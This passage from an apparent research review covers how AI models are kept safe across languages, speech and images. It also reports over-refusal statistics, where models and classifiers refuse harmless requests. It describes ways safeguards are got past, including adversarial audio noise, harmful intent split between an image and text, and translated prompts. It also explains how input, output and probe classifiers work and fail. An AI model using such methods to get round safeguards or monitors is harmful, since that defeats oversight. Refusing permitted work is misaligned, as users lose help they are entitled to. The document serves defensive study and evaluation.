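where *M*(*x*) is the model's internal representation of a harmful example, **v** is a random vector and *c* sets its size. Training scrambles what the model represents when it reads harmful material. NPO, the other method, makes the model less likely to produce its original responses to harmful questions, without giving it a preferred answer. Both also train on harmless examples to preserve ordinary abilities, and accuracy on image questions fell by only a point or two.

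An important drawback doesn't show up in the scores. After RMU, 94.0% of the answers to harmful questions were irrelevant and only 4.8% were refusals. After NPO, about half were refusals. An irrelevant answer gives no help to someone with a harmful purpose, but it also leaves a user who asked in good faith without an explanation.

RMU also wasn't safer on every test. On SPA-VL's harmful questions in their original wording, its attack success rate was 17.7%, compared with 14.3% for VLGuard training. However, its over-refusal rate there was lower, at 18.1% compared with 68.7%.

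The objection is strong against VLGuard as built, but weaker against fine-tuning in general. GPT-4 wrote VLGuard's questions, and its phrasing habits gave the fine-tuned model a shortcut. A developer could balance the opening words across safe and unsafe questions, as HaloGuard's team balanced harmful translations with harmless ones. Other shortcuts might remain, so the safety test should include reworded questions whichever method the developer uses.

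### Speech: check a transcript or train on recordings?

The simplest way to protect a speech model is to transcribe the recording and run a text classifier on the transcript, which lets a developer reuse existing text safeguards. A developer can also train the main model on spoken harmful requests paired with refusals, using text-to-speech software to make the recordings from existing text datasets.

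Transcription errors can hide a harmful meaning, just as translation errors can. In a hypothetical example, a text classifier catches 90% of harmful requests, and transcripts preserve the meaning of 97% of requests in a familiar accent and 85% in an unfamiliar one. Recall would then be 87.3% for the first group of speakers and 76.5% for the second, a gap of about 11 points due to accent alone.

A plain transcript also leaves out everything but the words. "Lovely singing" can be praise or mockery, depending on the tone. The speaker may sound like a young child, or someone may be shouting threats in the background, and either could change which answer is safe.

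Losing the tone of speech in transcription can sometimes help. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that the way a harmful request is spoken can change whether a model complies. A calm or friendly voice can't affect a classifier that receives only an accurate transcript.

A model's refusal of harmful text requests can carry over completely to clear speech. *SPIRIT* (2025), a study of how to defend speech models, tested the same harmful questions as text on Qwen2-Audio's underlying language model and as clean speech on Qwen2-Audio itself. The attack success rate was 0% in both cases. Adding random noise to the speech didn't change it, but noise computed specifically to defeat the model raised it to 79.5%.

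Results differ between models and tests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports 7.1% attack success for plainly spoken harmful requests with no defence. In *Now You Hear Me*, which used persuasive framings, the average success rate against an OpenAI model was about ten points higher in speech than in text, while Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable in text. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on audio models, concludes that text safety often transfers partly to speech but frequently fails when someone manipulates the audio signal directly.

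Checking the content of a recording catches only some of these failures. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* found that an input guard could filter openly harmful speech but was much weaker when an innocent-looking context surrounded the harmful request, or when an attacker tried many variations of the sound. A second defence cut the success rates of two attacks based on such variations from 45.8% to 9.8% and from 22.3% to 2.2%. The two defences also affected the models' usefulness differently, so a developer would have to measure that effect for each.

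These findings suggest that spoken training data should include varied accents, tones and background sounds, which are closer to the conditions in which models fail. *Now You Hear Me* also recommends that training take delivery into account. Reading a text dataset aloud in one clear voice would add little for a model like Qwen2-Audio, which already refuses clean speech. The failures alone don't show how much more varied training would help. Measuring that would require before-and-after results like VLGuard's, with the same requests tested as text and as speech.

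### Classifiers that read images

A multimodal classifier checks images directly, so it doesn't need a caption. SingGuard, the Ant Group classifier, accepts text, images or both, and its training data includes about 600,000 multimodal examples. *SingGuard* reports that the eight-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 0.91 both on six image-only tests and on eight tests that combine images with text. The same version averaged 0.87 on text prompts. Its image scores are no lower than its text score, but the tests differ too much to show that it handles images better than text.

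Older classifiers did much worse on images. Llama Guard 3 Vision averaged 0.47 on the image-only tests and failed almost completely on photographs of weapons, with an F1 of 0.0025. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, averaged 0.66.

LLaVAShield, a 2026 classifier designed for multi-turn conversations, is SingGuard's closest open competitor on images with text, with an average F1 of 0.88 across eight tests. Two of those tests come from its developers' own dataset, and it scored 0.97 and 0.99 on them. Without those two, LLaVAShield averages 0.85 and SingGuard averages 0.90.

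F1 again hides large differences in false-positive rates. SingGuard's developers also built a benchmark with many harmless images on sensitive subjects such as medicine and art. The table gives recall and false-positive rates on two parts of it. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Classifier | Recall, images | False positives, images | Recall, cross-modal attacks | False positives, cross-modal attacks |
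|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 96.1% | 14.9% | 91.7% | 6.1% |
| SingGuard-2B | 91.5% | 12.4% | 92.1% | 4.9% |
| LLaVAShield 7B | 99.2% | 67.6% | 97.7% | 37.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 72.1% | 11.5% | 37.1% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 53.0% | 8.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |

LLaVAShield catches nearly all the harmful images but also flags two-thirds of the harmless ones, which would make it unusable as an automatic filter for a medical or art website. SingGuard has a much better balance, but it had an advantage because the same team designed the benchmark around the safety categories used in SingGuard's training. The table omits SingGuard-4B because its published image figures match its results on PolyGuardPrompts, a text test, to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

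### When harmless parts combine into harm

Some messages are harmful only when the picture and the words are read together. A photograph of a cemetery is harmless, and so is the sentence "I've saved you a place here", but sending them together to a former partner is a threat. An image classifier would pass the photograph and a text classifier would pass the sentence, so running the two separately would miss the threat.

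To train SingGuard on such cases, its developers split a harmful intent between an image and a text so that each looks harmless alone. Their benchmark's cross-modal attacks include pairs made this way, along with older methods such as writing the harmful words in the image. GuardReasoner-VL does well on single images, with an average F1 of 0.86 on the public tests, but it detects only 37.1% of these attacks. A classifier's performance on images alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges an image and text together.

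Hateful memes pose a similar problem, because the insult often depends on both the caption and the picture. SingGuard-8B scored 0.86 on a public set of these memes, slightly below GPT-5.1's 0.88, even though it beat GPT-5.1 on all five other image tests.

VLGuard's training examples don't cover this kind of harm well, because the harm in them is always in either the image or the instruction about it. Turning the image into text could help if one classifier processes the description and the user's sentence together. But the description has to mention the right detail. If a caption called the cemetery "a green hillside with trees", the classifier's input would contain no sign of the threat.

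## What do input and output classifiers add around a deployed model?

Classifiers around a model can stop most of the harmful exchanges that its own safety training lets through. In a test published in January 2025, Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get chemical-weapons help from Claude from 86% to 4.4%. Classifiers should help more with images and encodings than with languages. The model usually answers a harmful question in a photograph with ordinary text, which a second classifier can check. But it usually answers a Swahili question in Swahili, which the second classifier may also handle poorly.

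### What each check can read

An input classifier evaluates only the request. An output classifier evaluates only the answer, whatever form the request took, and an exchange classifier evaluates both. For example, the answer "Mix the two and leave them overnight" could refer to flour and yeast or to a pair of dangerous chemicals. An output classifier lacks the information to distinguish these cases, but an exchange classifier has it because the two substances are named in the request.

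Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the model produces only text and typically responds in the user's language. This makes an output check valuable for images, because it still receives ordinary text when the input check misses a harmful question in a photograph. It also receives ordinary text when the model answers a Base64 request in plain English. In both cases, the output check should do about as well as if the user had typed the question in English.

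If the input check misinterprets a Swahili question and the model answers in Swahili, an output check trained on the same languages will probably have trouble with the answer too. The output check has some advantage, because the answer is usually longer and may contain chemical names, formulas or code that look much the same in any language. An exchange check has more text to work with, but it is no better at processing Swahili.

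### When failures coincide

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, an input check misses 20% of them, and an output check would miss a harmful answer to 10% of them. These figures are invented. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.2%

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 20 lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. But if the requests that defeat the model also defeat both classifiers, that number rises to 1,000 (10%), and the classifiers add nothing.

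An unfamiliar language moves the result towards the higher figure. The next example keeps the same averages but splits the requests by language, with failures independent within each row.

| Invented example | Share of harmful requests | Model complies | Input check misses | Output check misses | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar languages | 90% | 5% | 15% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Unfamiliar language | 10% | 55% | 65% | 55% | 19.7% |
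| All requests | 100% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |

Ten times as many requests get through as the averages imply, and nearly all of them are in the unfamiliar language. In a test limited to familiar languages, 0.04% would get through.

Real systems are likely to have this problem, because a shortage of text in a language can weaken both the model and its classifiers. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the two were also closely related, because the classifiers were fine-tuned versions of a smaller Claude model and protected a larger Claude model.

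### How written rules become a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. The chemical-weapons version blocks help with making or acquiring the most tightly controlled chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry, cooking and common medicines.

A model without safety training then wrote requests covering both lists, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team translated the examples between languages, paraphrased them and applied known jailbreaking techniques, sometimes combining several changes. Each change keeps the original meaning and label, so one English example can become many training examples. The team also added attacks written by a model and a large pool of harmless text.

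The list of permitted topics helps train the classifier not to treat chemistry itself as dangerous. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a constitution that similarly protects legitimate uses, including journalism and support for victims.

Using more kinds of transformation generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at the same limit on false positives. The experiment varied the number of transformations, so it doesn't show how much translation contributed.

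After each token, the output classifier updates a score that predicts whether the full answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. This lets users watch the answer appear as the model writes it, but they may read something harmful before it stops. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak outputs, this happened in 1.17% of cases.

### What the 2025 classifiers achieved

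Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions, from a bounty on the first-generation system. That may have been a later bounty.

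On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with safety training alone. The prototype's input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a public product.

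Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. This version produced the fall from 86% to 4.4%, on attacks that included disguises absent from the training data. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more on harmless chemistry questions. Inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and answers 607, so the input classifier processed most of the text.

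The output classifier did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest this happened because the unfamiliar disguises didn't necessarily make Claude's answers unusual, and often made them worse in ways that looked suspicious.

### The 2026 successor

In further testing, Anthropic found exchanges in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier then checks the answer in small batches, using the request as context.

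This cost 50% more than the earlier design. To save money, the team had a cheap first stage screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed:

probability of harm = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the model's activations at the current token, **w** and *b* are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so training gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. This avoids penalizing the probe for scoring a harmless opening as safe.

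If the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier reads the exchange too. The system combines their raw scores, before σ converts them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The table compares the successive designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

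| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange check | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange check | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, and Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the main model. The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is stronger evidence of improvement, although Anthropic also changed the guarded model and some of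 the test questions.

How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is just under a third. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

Using a probe alongside a classifier may also make it less likely that both fail on the same attack. On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than two ordinary classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

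That result may not extend to unfamiliar languages. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests in Twi, Hausa and Amharic barely activated the English refusal direction in smaller open models. A probe trained mainly on English could miss such requests for a similar reason. The probe may still have an advantage over a small classifier because it uses the main model's activations, and the main model may know the language better.

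A two-stage design also makes the first stage more important. Separate input and output checks can each block an exchange, but in a two-stage design the larger classifier runs only on what the probe flags. It therefore can't correct the probe's misses, even in languages it handles better. Anthropic can partly compensate by setting a low threshold for the probe, because a false alarm there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

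### The safeguards on Claude Fable

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organizations must apply for access to Mythos. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 uses a probe followed by a trained classifier, as in the 2026 design.

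When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the app tells the user. This is called fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology and chemistry requests currently go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Those models have their own safeguards and may still refuse. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API must enable fallback themselves.

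At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests, Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, and the 5% includes correctly flagged requests.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

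Anthropic later reduced false alarms by rewriting the biology rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

Falling back to a weaker model could be especially useful in languages where classifiers raise many false alarms. A Hindi speaker whose harmless question triggers a classifier gets the weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. But if classifiers flag harmless questions more often in Hindi than in English, Hindi speakers will get the better model less often than English speakers.

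### What users lose

Broad safeguards can make a strong model much less useful in the subjects they cover. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about how the safeguards affected independent tests, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those that fell back to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks fell back. The tasks in the two groups differed, so the five-point gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of fallback.

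SC Media reported complaints from security researchers at launch. One researcher, from IBM, said Fable refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection to cybersecurity.

The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's own question is harmless. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request that its classifiers block before the answer begins, so a false alarm can waste users' time and cost them money.

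Telling users about a block can also lead to more false positives. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes an apology from Anthropic for making some safeguards invisible. The company wrote that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

### Which harms and languages the results cover

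These classifiers target a few dangers that could cause very large losses. Those in the 2025 and 2026 papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable's classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, much of advanced biology, some work on building frontier AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning or copy its abilities. Anthropic also uses cybersecurity and biology classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

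Most of the harms in multilingual safety tests fall outside that list. The constitution for the 2025 chemical-weapons classifier even listed phishing scams and fake IDs as things not to flag, leaving them to other safeguards. Such a classifier would not flag the Filipino question on educating the Badjao, even if it worked well in Filipino.

Anthropic does not break down its headline results for attack success, refusals and compute by language or modality. The system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 list multilingual tests under capabilities, and their cybersecurity sections divide safeguard results by type of task.

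HaloGuard and SingGuard report results by language group or modality, but those results come from testing the classifiers alone, so they don't show how often a harmful request in Hindi or in a photograph would get past a complete system.

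## How much of the gap have frontier models closed since 2024?

The best models have almost no gap for direct harmful requests in widely spoken languages. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in seven languages, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests in each, and its worst result was in English. The evidence is much weaker for low-resource languages, images and attackers who keep trying until they succeed. The change since 2024 is also hard to measure, because researchers have mostly tested each year's leading models with different prompts and judges, and some of the 2024 models already had no clear gap.

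### Where frontier models stood in 2024

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested five leading models of the time in the 24 official languages of the European Union. In each language, every model received 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that only sound harmful. Google Translate supplied the translations, and GPT-4o mini labelled each response as an answer, a refusal or unclear. The team then fitted a curve to see whether models answered more harmful prompts in languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, the public archive of the web:

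probability of answering a harmful prompt = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × log share))

A negative *b* means a model is less safe in languages with less web text. The table gives *b* for each model. The other two columns show the expected rates, from a simpler straight-line fit, in a language that makes up 1% of Common Crawl, about the share of Czech.

| Model | *b* | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
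|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 1.0% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 1.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 4.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | 6.4% | 37% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | 7.7% | 39% |

The link with web text was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. Claude and Gemini each answered only a few dozen harmful prompts across all 24 languages, so the study could easily have missed a modest gap. They also refused most of the harmless prompts, which came from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals, but the two models were consistent across languages partly because they refused nearly everything that sounded dangerous. None of the five models refused significantly more harmless prompts in languages with less web text.

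Only three of the 24 languages (Latvian, Irish and Maltese) count as low-resource, so the study provides little evidence about the languages where earlier researchers had found the largest gaps. Some responses were also wrongly counted as unsafe because translation had made the prompt harmless. A native speaker checked 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had answered in Latvian and found two such cases. In one, a question about how to take advantage of marginalized groups in business became a question about how to use those groups' advantages, and GPT-4o recommended hiring a diverse workforce.

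OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares GPT-4o's responses to the same prompts in text and in audio generated with text-to-speech software. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. The two-point gap in unsafe answers is small, but the audio was clear, and speech models fail much more often when someone alters the sound.

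### The largest test since then

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues at Stanford gave the 315 MultiJail prompts to 16 models in ten languages. They ran most models at four randomness settings, making 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, counting an answer as unsafe if it gave any usable detail, even after a refusal.

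| Family | Models | Attack success across configurations | Safest model | Least safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 2.3–4.4% | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 2.9–3.0% | DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek Chat |
| GPT | 3 | 4.2–6.6% | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Gemini | 6 | 3.5–11.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) |
| Grok | 4 | 5.3–28.1% | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning |

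Most of these are small or fast models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku, so the results don't describe the same developers' flagships. They allow a rough comparison over time, and newer models were not always safer. Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, was safer than Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was safer than the preview of Gemini 3 Flash. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was safer than the older GPT-4o mini. Changing the randomness settings moved any one model's rate by about 2.5 points at most, so those settings can't explain these differences.

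The rates for the GPT family also look similar to the 6.0% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on the non-English MultiJail prompts in 2023. This similarity doesn't show a lack of progress, since GPT-4 was a flagship model and the 2023 study used a different judge. The choice of judge matters even within the new study, where the attack success rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescored its answers.

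Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any other language, but GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies would predict. Many of the 22 are the same model at different settings: they consist of four Grok models at four settings each, the only DeepSeek model at four settings, and two Claude configurations. When each model is counted once, using a single configuration, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

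Grok's reversal is large. Across all its configurations, attack success was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues read 300 prompts and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found the same model giving detailed help in English but a short refusal in a low-resource language. DeepSeek's reversal matters less in practice because its overall attack success rate was only about 3%.

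On a second dataset, a sample of 3,080 XSafety prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out and eight GPT configurations had replaced them. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on the test. Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes the reversal. Some models may simply be more cautious in other languages, but MultiJail has no matching set of harmless prompts to test this.

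### Separating an unsafe model from a bad translation

An attack success rate can't show whether a failure in Bengali comes from the model, the language or one badly translated prompt. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the "student" is a model, the "question" is a harmful prompt, and a safe response is a correct answer:

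probability of a safe answer = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. The terms in the first inner bracket describe how safe the model is, and those in the second describe how hard the prompt is to handle safely. When the two brackets are equal, the model answers safely half the time. The table shows an invented example with one model and two prompts that are equally hard in English.

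| Term | What it measures | Either prompt, English | First prompt, language X | Second prompt, language X, mistranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* | The model's general safety | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *δ* | How much safer this model is in this language than in English | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| *β* | The prompt's difficulty in English | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| *γ* | The extra difficulty of this language for every model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
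| *τ* | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| *α* | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Probability of a safe answer | 95% | 88% | 27% |

For the first prompt in language X, the calculation is σ(2 × [0.7 − (−0.3)]) = σ(2), or 88%. The fall from 95% reflects the model's own weakness in X and the general difficulty of X. The second prompt's score falls to 27% because of *τ*, so a researcher would know to check that prompt's translation before attributing the drop to the model.

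Without some assumptions, the same failures could be attributed to either a hard language or many hard prompts. Zhang and colleagues assumed that most values of *τ* are close to zero. They also chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language to put the languages on a common scale.

Outside English, prompt-specific problems were most common in the languages with the least text. *τ* was larger than the general effect of the language for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The extreme cases included the question about hot-wiring a car, with a *τ* of 8.6 in Swahili and 8.2 in Bengali. The Bengali translation changed a question about selling drugs to children into one about selling them medicine. Native speakers rated the translations as poor in six of the 50 most extreme cases, compared with about two expected by chance.

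Culture may explain some of the others. Native speakers reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One prompt was a request for a person's Social Security number, an American identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a plausible cause because 30 prompts is a small sample.

Grok failed to understand the prompt most often in Javanese, in about 4% of answers. Excluding those answers raised the success rate of attacks on Grok in Javanese only from 15.4% to 16.1%, about six points below the rate in English.

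The equation predicted withheld results well, with an AUC of 0.94 when the team withheld results at random and 0.88 when it withheld a whole language. For a new family of models, a simple record of how often each prompt had failed in each language predicted slightly better than the equation, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.83. The method is therefore more useful for diagnosing a tested model than for forecasting how another developer's model will behave.

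### Open models differ just as much

The direction of the gap also varies among open-weight models. Neuwinger and colleagues, who built the MSafeTemp data, tested eight of them on 200 harmful HarmBench requests in English and on translations across 60 languages. The table also shows how often each model refused harmless counterparts of the requests, and how often attacks succeeded when the team added jailbreak wording to localized versions. All figures are percentages.

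| Model | Attack success, English originals | Attack success, translated | Over-refusal | Attack success with jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 31.8 |
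| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 16.6 |

Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, best balanced avoiding harmful answers with answering harmless requests. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests before and after translation, and it refused few harmless ones. On a second set of requests, nearly all of them disguised, it still gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of the translated requests, but it refused 17% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS was about as safe as Qwen3.5 but refused many more harmless requests on both sets.

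Olmo is the clearest example of why testing only in English is not enough. It refused all 200 English requests but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translations. Llama, by contrast, gave harmful answers to 13% of the English requests and only 5.3% of the translations. It also did worst in English on the disguised requests.

The two columns differ in wording as well as language. The English column uses the original prompts, while the translations came from templates with new phrases in the slots. For Apertus 8B, attack success in English was 8.5% on the original prompts and 5.5% on prompts made from templates. Comparing its 10.1% on translations with the 8.5% therefore understates the effect of language.

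Attack success fell between the first version and version 1.5 of the eight-billion-parameter Apertus model, but the gap between translated and English requests did not narrow. The success rate dropped from 10.1% to 1.9% on translated requests and from 8.5% to zero on English ones, so the gap went from 1.6 to 1.9 points. On the disguised requests, the gap narrowed from 6.2 to 2.1 points. Over-refusal more than doubled on both sets, so some of the improvement may come from a general increase in refusals.

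### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 is unusually useful because it gives results for both harmful and harmless requests in each language. The company ran about 6,000 handwritten prompts in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi. The non-English figures in the table are averages of the card's rates for the other six languages.

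| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, other six | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.28% | 0.37% | 0.74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 2.16% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.35% | 0.04% | 0.30% |

The two Opus models gave fewer harmful answers outside English, but they also refused more harmless requests there. They seem more cautious in other languages rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Sonnet and Haiku did worse outside English on both measures, which is a real but very small safety gap. The card leaves out error margins for individual languages, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

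Anthropic says these tests are nearly saturated, with recent models scoring too close to 100% to be told apart. To address this, it generated 140,000 harder prompts, with harmful requests worded to hide their purpose and harmless ones given long academic justifications. Sonnet 4.5 had refused fewer harmless requests than the other three models on the easy test, at 0.09% overall. On the hard test it refused more than any of them, at 8.5%, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Anthropic ran the hard test only in English, so a harder test in Hindi or Arabic might reveal a language gap that the easy test doesn't show.

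The seven languages also include no African language and none with as little text as Javanese. Independent testing suggests the differences may be larger than Anthropic's table shows. Vij and colleagues reported a margin of 10 to 15 points from the safety institutes' joint test, far wider than any in the table.

According to the card, Anthropic found during training that an early version of Opus 4.6 refused too many harmless prompts, a problem that measuring attack success alone would not have revealed. The company traced the refusals to prompts containing images and reduced them with further training.

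Newer models have not improved steadily on ordinary harmful requests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless ones. Two months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.1's successor, so the figures in the table describe models several releases old.

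Google's model cards for Gemini report multilingual and image safety as a change from the previous Gemini model, which doesn't show how far a language lags behind English. A two-point fall in Swahili, for example, would look the same whether Swahili had started level with English or far behind it. A plus sign can also mean a worse result, because some scores count violations.

Testing more languages need not cost much. Kanepajs and colleagues spent about $135 on model fees to test five models with 200 prompts in each of 24 languages, though human checks of the translations and answers would add to the cost. They recommend that the EU require developers of the most powerful models to report the models' multilingual abilities and vulnerability to translated attacks.

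### Why image and text scores are hard to compare

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons of frontier models across text and images. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, ByteDance and xAI. The table gives the percentage of responses that were safe.

| Model | Text, ordinary tests | Images with text, ordinary tests | Text, attacks | Images with text, attacks |
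|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 54.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 82.5 | 41.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 78.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 31.4 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 68.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 |

The table's text and image columns come from different prompts, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 has closed the image gap or that all five models resist attacks better when the attacks contain images.

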